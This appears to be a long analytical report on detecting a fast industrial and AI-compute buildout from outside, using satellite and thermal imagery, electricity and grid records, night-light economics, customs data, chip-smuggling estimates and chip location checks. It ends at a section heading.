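Floor area is more useful for catching exaggeration. If a company said it could make a million humanoid robots a year in a single-storey building of 500,000 square feet, it would be claiming an annual output of two robots per square foot, twenty times that of a car factory, which would justify asking for an explanation. Images can therefore help verify a declared capacity, at least by ruling out the wildest claims, but they are poor at measuring undeclared production.

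### Searching whole regions

All of this assumes that the analyst has a list of robot factories. Compiling one without news reports would mean searching a great deal of land. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a seminar on a university experiment, commercial satellites take high-resolution images of millions of square kilometres a day, and a human analyst can review about 100 of those square kilometres. Each million square kilometres would therefore take about 10,000 analysts, so most of the searching has to be automated.

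Software has for years been good at finding objects with a distinctive shape in satellite images. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reported an average accuracy of 98.2 per cent for software trained on fewer than 100 examples. *SolarNet* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) mapped 439 solar farms in China, covering nearly 2,000 square kilometres in total. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched all 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania in two hours on a single graphics chip and flagged 3,200 fracking wells.

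The solar result is useful because a fast buildout would need new power plants, and solar farms are hard to mistake for anything else. Robot factories lack the kind of distinctive feature that the other results relied on. A missile site, for example, has a layout that almost nothing else shares. Even for a site like that, test-set accuracy can be misleading when the software has to search a whole region. If a system divided Pennsylvania into one-kilometre squares and wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of them, it would produce about 2,100 false alarms. The error rate would presumably be much higher for a building as plain-looking as an assembly hall.

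The closest thing to a general search for new factories is SMART, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its first task was to find heavy construction of any kind on sites larger than 8,000 square metres and follow each site from preparation to completion (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, 2023). *Tracking Changes on Earth's Surface*, a summary of the challenge, reports that the data cover 27 regions and include over 1,000 labelled construction sites, plus 500 changes that resemble construction.

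Even a system that did this perfectly could not single out robot factories, because the programme's definition of heavy construction includes hospitals, shopping malls and blocks of flats, and its industrial category groups factories with warehouses, power plants and ports. The definition excludes solar farms. One region of about 400 square kilometres near Dubai had more than 250 relevant sites between 2014 and 2021, or roughly 30 a year. Dubai builds unusually fast, but anyone tracking a rapid industrial buildout would be watching places that also build fast.

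The size limit could matter too. RoboFab's 70,000 square feet is about 6,500 square metres. The limit applies to the whole construction site, including roads and parking, so a new factory like RoboFab would probably narrowly qualify. The same production line installed in an existing building wouldn't show up.

*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the systems developed for the programme. The system first searches a region using images with ten-metre pixels, combining each satellite's images into one picture per year to reduce the effect of clouds and other noise. It discards candidate sites smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres, then examines the rest with two-metre pixels to decide when site preparation began and when construction ended. Over 18 months,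 the system's F1 score for the broad search improved, even in test regions that the developers had not seen. The F1 score penalises both missed sites and false alarms, and the paper presents the scores only as a chart. Estimating how many factories such a search would miss in practice would require separate figures for the two kinds of error.

Yearly images are reasonable for studying eight years of past construction but would be awkward for tracking a fast buildout. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China. Such a factory could be shipping robots before a yearly search had a full year of images to combine. A search could use monthly images instead, but it would have more trouble with clouds and would probably raise more false alarms.

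Researchers are still working on these problems. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) uses Sentinel-2 images and the SMART labels to build a set of questions about construction sites for AI models to answer. The Federation of American Scientists still calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual", even though they are easier to recognise than robot factories.

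Automated search can realistically produce a list of new industrial buildings for people to check by other means. A recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $500 each, monthly images of 1,000 candidate sites would cost $6 million a year. A government could easily afford that but a small research group could not, and whoever bought the images would still have to work out which of the buildings made robots.

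### Night shifts and heat

Frequent images can reveal something about how busy a site is. *Smartflow* (2025) reports that BlackSky, a commercial satellite company, can photograph a place up to 15 times a day. Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues, in *Detection via Persistence* (2018), tested this approach at an industrial plant under construction. They ordered images from seven companies over two weeks and received about two a day, including six within 25 hours. From those six, analysts could see vehicle numbers rise and fall and work out where labourers arrived and left. Software also found thousands of changes in fewer than 50 images, of which the team analysed only a fraction.

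That trial depended on people and vehicles, so there would be less to see at an automated plant. It also depended on daylight, as BlackSky's 15 daily images do. Even hourly optical images from dawn to dusk can't show whether a factory runs at night. This is a serious gap because, in Binder's model, longer working hours are the quickest way to raise output. A factory that went from one shift to three could triple its production without looking any different by day.

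Thermal cameras can work at night. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) describes a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, where the largest mine uses about 700 megawatts. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres and came from HotSat-1, a satellite owned by the British company SatVu. SatVu says the heat from chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site are active. Payload, a space-industry publication, suggests that investors could use such images to learn when a data centre starts up, perhaps before its owner announces it.

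SatVu has a product to sell, and neither account compares the image with the site's actual power use. In December 2025, a SatVu executive promoted the image as a way to see activity "as it occurs", but it was probably about two years old, because HotSat-1 had failed in December 2023. SatVu had no satellite to take another image until it launched the replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026.

The Stanford experiment is better evidence that thermal images can add useful information. Analysts combined them with ordinary images and public information, and confirmed that a previously dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably operating. But a reactor produces a lot of heat, and the analysts knew where it was. Stanford HAI also says that no automatic method can tell whether a suspected weapons site is actively making weapons, because the signs are subtle, vary from site to site and are often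 deliberately hidden. A robot factory's owners may not want to hide it, but the signs of its activity would still be subtle.

HotSat's resolution is high enough to observe a robot factory, since a building the size of RoboFab would cover about 530 pixels. But robot assembly is hard to detect because it produces little heat compared with a data centre or a furnace, and a warm roof in January may only mean that the heating is on. Machining metal parts should be easier to detect, although the heat wouldn't show whether the parts were for robots.

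Where there is a usable heat signal, an analyst needs many images to estimate how much of the day a plant runs. Suppose a plant is warm only while it runs, and a satellite passes over at random hours. A plant with one eight-hour shift would be warm in a third of the images, and a plant with two shifts in two-thirds. With 20 images, the measured share would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so the analyst could tell the two apart. With four images, the typical error would be about 24 points, too large to tell them apart reliably. If the satellite always passed at the same hour, more images wouldn't help, since they would all sample the same shift.

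### Steel, cement and copper

Heavy industry is a more promising target. Blast furnaces and cement kilns are large, stand in the open and run extremely hot. They matter because a full industrial explosion would need far more metal and concrete, and Binder expects metals to grow early. SatVu plans to track these plants by their heat, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026). This is still only a plan, and it has not been validated against what the plants produced.

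A hot furnace is almost certainly operating, but it could be making much less than it did last month if the operator has slowed it down. To estimate tonnes of steel, an analyst would need to compare thermal readings with production records at a number of plants, then test the result on plants left out of the comparison. Epoch AI could check at least some of its cooling estimates against permits and known chip counts. Without similar checks, thermal readings of steel plants would show only which furnaces were lit and, over many months, whether the number of lit furnaces was growing.

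Copper would need its own comparison. A smelter's heat might show how busy it is, but much of the world's copper moves between countries before it is made into wire, so the smelter may be far from the factory that uses the metal. Likewise, heat from a country's steel furnaces could rise because it was exporting more steel, while the new factories were being built in a neighbouring country.

Metal output would also be of very little use for tracking the early stages. If a humanoid weighs 70 kilograms, a million of them weigh 70,000 tonnes, which a large steelworks can produce in about a week. No one could distinguish that from normal variation in steel output. The factories, power stations and machine tools for a much larger buildout would eventually use enough metal to notice, but by then robot production could be well past a million a year.

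## What electricity data reveal about new industry

An electricity meter can show whether a factory runs at night, which a daytime photograph cannot. Utilities meter every factory on the grid for billing, so much of the information an observer would want already exists. But utilities keep most of it confidential, and the public figures usually combine thousands of customers.

### Who holds the records

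| Record | Who holds it | Level of detail | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter | The utility and its customer | 15 minutes to an hour, for one site | About a day, rarely public |
| Connection request | The utility and the grid operator | One entry per project | None, since it comes months or years before the site uses power |
| Regional load | The grid operator | Five minutes to an hour, for a region | Minutes to hours, often public |
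| Sales by sector | National statistics offices | A month, for a state or country | Weeks to months |
| Manufacturing energy survey | National statistics offices | A year, for a whole industry | Often two years or more |

Public electricity data on factories are published late, and the data available sooner cover whole regions. In the United States, most of these data come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency. The EIA runs ten electricity surveys, one of them daily, of companies that produce, transmit, deliver or sell power (EIA, 2025). A company that sells power can report how much its industrial customers bought without knowing what they made. China, which makes most of the world's humanoid robots, publishes electricity use every month, but only for very broad sectors.

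Connection requests are the earliest sign of new industry in electricity data, because a large site has to ask for power long before it uses any. But companies request power for far more than they will build. In August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests from more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres. The requests totalled over 474 gigawatts, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, on a grid whose record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. The state's chief utility regulator had said in June that much of this demand would never arrive. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 totalling 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study.

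An observer would have to follow each request until the site opened or the developer gave up. The US Department of Energy wants similar tracking at PJM, the grid operator that serves Chicago and much of the Midwest and East Coast. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) quotes the department on the value of being able to "continuously track" whether projects enter service, shrink or disappear. The department wants to charge the right customers for new power plants, but the same record would show how much of a planned buildout went ahead.

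### What a load curve shows

A load curve is a plot of a site's power use over time. A data centre's curve is fairly flat day and night, although large AI training runs can make it jump within seconds. At a factory with one shift, power use climbs in the morning, dips at lunch and falls in the evening and at weekends. An aluminium smelter's power use stays almost level for months, because the metal in its cells would solidify if the power failed for more than a few hours. The power use of an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel, rises and falls with each batch, roughly once an hour.

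Load curves are especially good at showing longer working hours. Suppose a factory draws 5 megawatts when it is working and 1 megawatt when it is idle. With a single eight-hour shift on weekdays, it works 40 of the week's 168 hours and averages just under 2 megawatts. If it never stops, it averages 5 megawatts and makes 4.2 times as many products in the same building. The utility would bill it for about two and a half times as much electricity. A register of customers' peak demand would show no change, because the peak is 5 megawatts either way.

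Automation would make a factory's load curve less distinctive. Without workers' breaks, a fully automated factory's electricity use would come to look like that of a small data centre. Analysts can't identify a factory's product even from a perfect load curve.

Analysts can roughly estimate how much computing a data centre does from its electricity use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose this as a way to find unauthorised sites, using grid data obtained by spies or by devices that measure grid activity. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Electricity use would be a much less reliable guide to robot production, because a factory that machines its own gears uses far more power per robot than one that buys them.

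### The power behind a million humanoids

No robot maker appears to have published the energy needed to build a humanoid, so an estimate has to start from other products. The World Steel Association, the International Aluminium Institute, the China Photovoltaic Industry Association and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association publish average energy use for their industries. For chips, one can estimate the average by dividing the roughly 25 terawatt-hours that the chip maker TSMC used in 2023 by the roughly 12 million wafers it shipped.

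The table applies these rounded figures to a million humanoids a year, each weighing 70 kilograms. The amount of each input per robot is an assumption. The last column gives average power, which is a year's energy divided by 8,760 hours, so one terawatt-hour a year becomes 114 megawatts.

| Product | Energy needed | Assumed use per humanoid | Average power for a million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
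| Primary aluminium | 14 MWh of electricity per tonne | 35 kg | 56 MW |
| Steel | 6 MWh per tonne, mostly from coal | 25 kg | 17 MW |
| Chips | 2 MWh per 300-millimetre wafer | One-twentieth of a wafer | 11 MW |
| Polysilicon, for solar panels | 60 MWh per tonne | None | None |
| Final assembly | 2 to 3 MWh per car, including heat | Between a tenth of a car's energy and all of it | About 30 to 290 MW |

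A humanoid needs no large paint shop and weighs about a twentieth as much as a car, so the lower end of the assembly range seems more likely. Producing the batteries, magnets and copper and machining the gears would add to the total. Even so, making a million humanoids a year would probably take a few hundred megawatts at most, less than 0.5 per cent of the Texas peak.

Production of the robots' materials would be no easier to see in electricity data than their assembly, even though smelting takes a lot of energy. At this scale, neither the aluminium nor the steel would stand out from a large plant's normal output. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes of aluminium a year draws about 800 megawatts and could supply the aluminium for all the robots in less than four weeks. The aluminium could also come from recycled scrap, which takes only about a twentieth of the energy.

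Running the robots could take more power than making them. If each one draws 500 watts for 20 hours a day, a year's production of a million robots would use about 420 megawatts on average, and each further year's production would add as much again. But the robots would charge wherever they worked, so this demand would appear as a small increase at many sites.

Materials production is easier to detect in electricity data when the buildout includes power plants. One gigawatt of solar panels contains about 2,200 tonnes of polysilicon, so making enough for 100 gigawatts of panels a year takes roughly 13 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.5 gigawatts of continuous power. That is five times the highest estimate for assembling the robots, and it is concentrated in a fairly small number of very large plants. Chinese polysilicon makers have recently had a lot of idle capacity, so they could meet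 such an order without constructing new buildings. Satellite images might therefore miss the increase in production, but it would show up in the plants' electricity use.

### What owners have to report

At the start of December 2026 the United States still had no regular national survey of data centres' electricity use. EIA (2026) began three voluntary pilot studies in March, after identifying 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, described data centres as a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into", according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. EIA had reason to make the studies voluntary, because in 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners and stopped when two of them sued.

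On 27 November EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover data centres designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment and have about 1,400 respondents. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would count too, so an owner couldn't avoid the survey by splitting a site into small halls. EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 but would publish only combined figures. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA has not yet said whether answering would be compulsory. Comments are open until 26 January 2027.

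商傳媒 also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, its annual survey of utilities. If so, the utilities' figures would provide a check on the data centres' own reports.

For now, totals for American data centres' electricity use come from models. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate of about 176 terawatt-hours for 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. The laboratory's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects 649 terawatt-hours for 2030. It multiplies expected equipment shipments by the power that each device should use. That is a sensible way to forecast demand, but it can't serve as an independent check on the number of chips, because that number is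 one of the inputs.

EIA has run a national survey of manufacturers' energy use every four years since 1988. In May 2026 it proposed a shorter survey, Form EIA-847, for the years in between (Federal Register, 2026). It would go to about 4,500 factories and ask about fuel, purchased electricity and power generated on site. Yearly data would be better for tracking an industry that might double in a year. But EIA would survey only a sample of factories and use it to produce totals for manufacturing, so the results could show a general rise in energy use without identifying any new robot factory.

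### Registers of large users

Grid operators have started to keep lists of individual sites, mainly because they worry about running short of power. Under a rule that took effect on 12 October 2026, utilities must tell PJM about very large users at a single site, including factories and data centres, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The threshold is 50 megawatts. In November PJM asked federal regulators to let it use its list as a baseline and study any request for more power, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. That would help to detect growth at existing sites if the owner asked for a bigger connection.

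Texas's Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), signed in June 2025, covers large electrical loads in general, so it would also apply to a big enough robot factory. The state's utility commission adopted the connection standards on 18 September 2026, after dropping a fee and relaxing some deadlines proposed in March (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The commission's staff have also drafted a standard contract that would require large users to disclose their energy and water use and would let ERCOT and the staff audit those disclosures. Comments on the draft close on 14 December.

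The main Texas rules apply at 75 megawatts, though Compute Law Blog reports a lower threshold of 10 megawatts for forecasting demand. If a hundred factories each made 10,000 humanoid robots a year, each factory would use about 0.3 to 3 megawatts, too little to appear in any register based on these thresholds. A single factory making all one million robots might well appear. The rules are therefore much more likely to reveal concentrated growth than the same growth spread over ordinary-sized plants.

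An audit that the governor ordered in August shows how much more officials can learn than the public can. ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data-centre projects, and 95 per cent answered. It then asked them for permission to publish their individual answers. By 3 December only six had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT has since offered to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates, but it won't name the projects that refuse.

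The European Union has a lower threshold. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use each year to a European database. The public sees combined figures, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. European law also requires big energy users in other industries to carry out energy audits or run energy management systems, but the EU has no similar database for factories.

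### Power that the grid doesn't record

Grid records understate a factory's electricity use when the site generates some of its own, known as behind-the-meter power. If a plant uses 50 megawatts and its own gas turbines supply 45, the utility's records show only 5. A plant with no grid connection doesn't appear in those records at all. Such isolated sites generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, according to the American Public Power Association, although they may still have to register with the state commission.

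Regulators have begun to deal with parts of this. In June 2026 federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users, including those with power behind the meter. All six have proposed new rules, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes as similar in direction but different in detail. In Texas, a large user that wants to share an existing power plant's connection under a net-metering arrangement has needed approval from the Public Utility Commission of Texas since March, as McGinnis Lochridge's *regulatory considerations for large loads co locating with natural gas generation* explains. That rule is for existing power plants, so it doesn't apply to a factory that installs new turbines. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that its pilot surveys of data centres include questions about power generated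 on site.

Generating power from gas leaves other records. A 100-megawatt plant that turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 20 million cubic feet of gas a day. The gas normally comes through a pipeline, and the pipeline company meters it. Large turbines usually need air permits as well. They also stand outdoors, as xAI's did in Memphis, so they can be photographed from above.

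Solar power takes up more room. Averaging 100 megawatts over the year requires about 400 megawatts of panels even in a sunny place, covering several square kilometres. Satellites can easily find a solar farm of that size, but they can't show what its electricity is used for. Panels on thousands of roofs are harder to count, and this may soon become more difficult. EIA proposed in 2025 to end its survey of solar-panel shipments, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Energy Agency Extends Its Electricity Data Paperwork*.

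### Growth inside an existing load

An established factory may hide growth better than a private power plant, even if nobody intends it to. If a steelworks uses 500 megawatts, give or take 5 per cent from month to month, that variation of 25 megawatts is larger than the combined demand of eight robot plants making 10,000 humanoids a year each, even on the highest estimate. A car maker that switched one of its lines to humanoids would not need a new grid connection, and its electricity use might fall.

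Wasil and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this trick, in which a state puts an unauthorised data centre inside a power plant. Inspectors could compare the plant's fuel use with the electricity it sends out, but a modest load can fall within the margin of error.

False figures are hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose a utility left a 100-megawatt factory out of its sales records. The power stations would still have produced the 0.9 terawatt-hours that the factory used in a year, so the missing electricity would appear to have been lost on the way to customers. On a grid that delivers 400 terawatt-hours and normally loses about 20, losses would rise by less than 5 per cent. An auditor might find the discrepancy with records from each substation, but almost certainly wouldn't with only the national totals.

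Economists have also used electricity data to test governments' claims about growth. Wasil and colleagues mention work suggesting that China exaggerated its GDP, because the reported growth didn't match the country's energy use. Such a mismatch is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a government lied, since an economy that moves from steel to software also grows faster than its electricity use.

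### Night lights as an outside check

Satellites can measure light at night without help from the government whose figures are being checked. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) compared night lights with official GDP in 188 countries between 1992 and 2008. They used images from American military weather satellites, averaged over each year's clear nights, with the brightness of each pixel (just under a square kilometre) recorded on a scale from 0 to 63. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in the same year, they found that 10 per cent more light was associated with about 3 per cent more GDP.

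Light is a noisy measure, so they combined it with the official figures instead of replacing them:

estimated growth = *w* × official growth + (1 − *w*) × growth predicted from lights

For countries with poor statistics, the best value of *w* was about one half. If such a country reported growth of 8 per cent while its lights implied 4, the combined estimate would be 6. The combined estimates differed from official ones by up to three percentage points a year.

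Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images of night-time lights to test whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true 4 per cent would be reported as 5.4. The gap was wider where governments had more to gain from exaggerating, and differences in economic structure or urbanisation did not explain it. The estimate assumes that light follows true growth in much the same way under both kinds of government, which nobody can check directly because nobody has the true growth figures.

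Gibson, Olivia and colleagues (2021) criticise the satellite data behind both studies. In *Which Night Lights Data Should We Use in Economics, and Where?*, they point out that the old images are blurred, reach their maximum brightness in city centres and lack a consistent calibration. They compared old images of Indonesia, China and South Africa with images from a newer sensor, and found the old ones a poor guide to GDP outside cities, where new factories and power plants are often built.

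The newer sensor would help with that, but it can't show how much output the light represents. These methods were built to measure steady growth of a few per cent a year over two decades, and a million humanoids would be far too few to affect a country's total. In a much larger buildout, machines that work in the dark would weaken the link between light and output, and no economy in the historical data could be used to estimate the new relationship.

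## Tracing AI chips

AI chips are probably the easiest industrial product to follow, because each one costs tens of thousands of dollars and only a few companies design them, make them or buy them in large numbers. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) tracks the flagship chips of five designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

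### From wafer to data centre

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, makes the processors for most AI chips on silicon wafers. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. A server maker puts the finished chips into servers and ships the servers to a data centre.

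Each step leaves records, only some of them public. TSMC and the memory makers have order books and publish their revenue. Chip designers report sales every quarter, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines those reports with analysts' estimates and press coverage to work out how many chips they sold. Servers have serial numbers and invoices, and customs officers record the servers that cross a border. At the site, the evidence is mostly permits, power connections and cooling equipment.

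Figures from the early steps in the supply chain can help check those from later ones. Suppose a designer reports selling a million chips that each need eight stacks of memory, but the memory makers delivered only six million stacks. Either one of the figures is wrong or the designer had memory in storage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) announced a database that allows this kind of comparison, with estimates of the quantities of wafers, packaging and memory that the leading designers use.

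Chips are harder to trace after the sale. A chip may pass through a distributor to a cloud company that rents it to somebody else. Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips, but most leading AI developers don't own the ones they use, so it needs separate estimates of who uses them.

### Counting what is missing

Material accounting compares what companies produced or imported with what an observer can locate. The difference shows how much is missing from the observer's list. For AI chips, the calculation is

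coverage = computing capacity at located sites ÷ computing capacity deployed worldwide

Epoch AI estimates the world's total AI computing capacity from chip sales, and the capacity at each site it lists mostly from the site's power. It gives both in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. On 3 December 2026, the listed sites held an estimated 46 per cent of the total, leaving about 54 per cent at sites Epoch AI hasn't listed. The 90 per cent interval for that unlisted share is 21 to 70 per cent.

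Most of the remainder is probably in data centres that Epoch doesn't cover. Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Small sites could account for much of the remainder. A 20-megawatt data centre could hold about 16,000 H100s, so a hundred of them could hold 1.6 million.

Epoch assumes that a chip starts work about three months after its sale. If the world's stock of computing grows 2.6-fold a year, about a fifth of all AI chips ever sold, measured by computing power, were sold in the past three months. Anyone who compared total sales with working sites without allowing for the delay would count those chips as missing, when they were only in transit or waiting for installation. Sales totals can also include chips that have since burned out.

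Better site surveys would narrow the interval, but the total and the site figures draw on the same sales estimates. Epoch infers a site's chips using ownership records that build on those estimates. If the estimates had the wrong mix of old and new chips, the error would affect both the total and the site figures.

A gap between the chips imported and the chips found means more when it concerns a single owner, because someone should be able to explain it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, roughly 50,000 fewer. Epoch's model still includes the possibility that none of the unaccounted-for chips reached China.

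### What customs records add

Epoch launched a database of AI chip imports in October 2026. It uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips end up. By this count, 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Customs forms have no category for AI chips. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a proxy, which covered $304 billion of world imports in 2023. A $30 million shipment under that code might contain a thousand AI chips or a much larger number of laptop processors. Servers have a separate code, but it also covers equipment with no AI chips. To convert a shipment's value into a number of chips, an analyst has to assume a price, so an error in the price causes an error in the count.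 The analyst also has to subtract chips that enter a country for assembly and leave inside a server, or they will be counted in two countries.

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal shipments that one of them missed. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide them than a Malaysian exporter does. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. An importing country may record where goods were made while the exporting country records the next port they went to, so servers that travelled through a third country could explain part of the gap.

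### How many chips have smugglers moved?

American export controls have given researchers a reason to study chips that people deliberately keep out of the records. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sells. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are fairly close, which is reassuring, although both ranges are very wide.

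The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch thinks it could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. If all 300,000 chips in the allegations had reached China, the total smuggled would be 375,000 at 80 per cent detection and 3 million at 10 per cent. Epoch's median of 25 per cent is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

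*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, gives a lower total. It extends an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group. The table uses Epoch's conversion of the CNAS figure.

| Smuggled into China, in H100-equivalents | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
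| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates overlap, but they share methods and evidence, so their agreement is only a weak sign that they are accurate. A single case can also change them substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of equipment.

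ChinaTalk also estimated that Chinese companies had access to a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The largest part, about 1 million, was in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, so import records would not show it as Chinese.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has come from at most 1,000 kilometres away:

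maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another machine. It is too coarse to show which building a chip is in, but it may show which country if a trusted server is nearby.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) lists several options, including site visits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and signal-based location checks. The Commerce Department would choose among them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" visits might give owners time to move chips before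 inspectors arrive, and that a later version of the bill gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the concern about advance warning is fair.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to vote on the final package, though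 it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

On 30 November Nvidia said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. The software runs on a customer's servers and sends readings to Nvidia, and on newer chips it can confirm that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a timetable nor the exact method for audits.

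Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each chip were as fast as two and a half H100s, together they would provide only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November partly addresses this. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, suppliers need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. Data centres that won't answer questions about their customers come under suspicion. The rule also requires licences for all advanced AI chips sent to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, but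 exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Those reports would be very useful for material accounting, although the rule's purpose is to slow China's AI development.

### Which chips a robot needs

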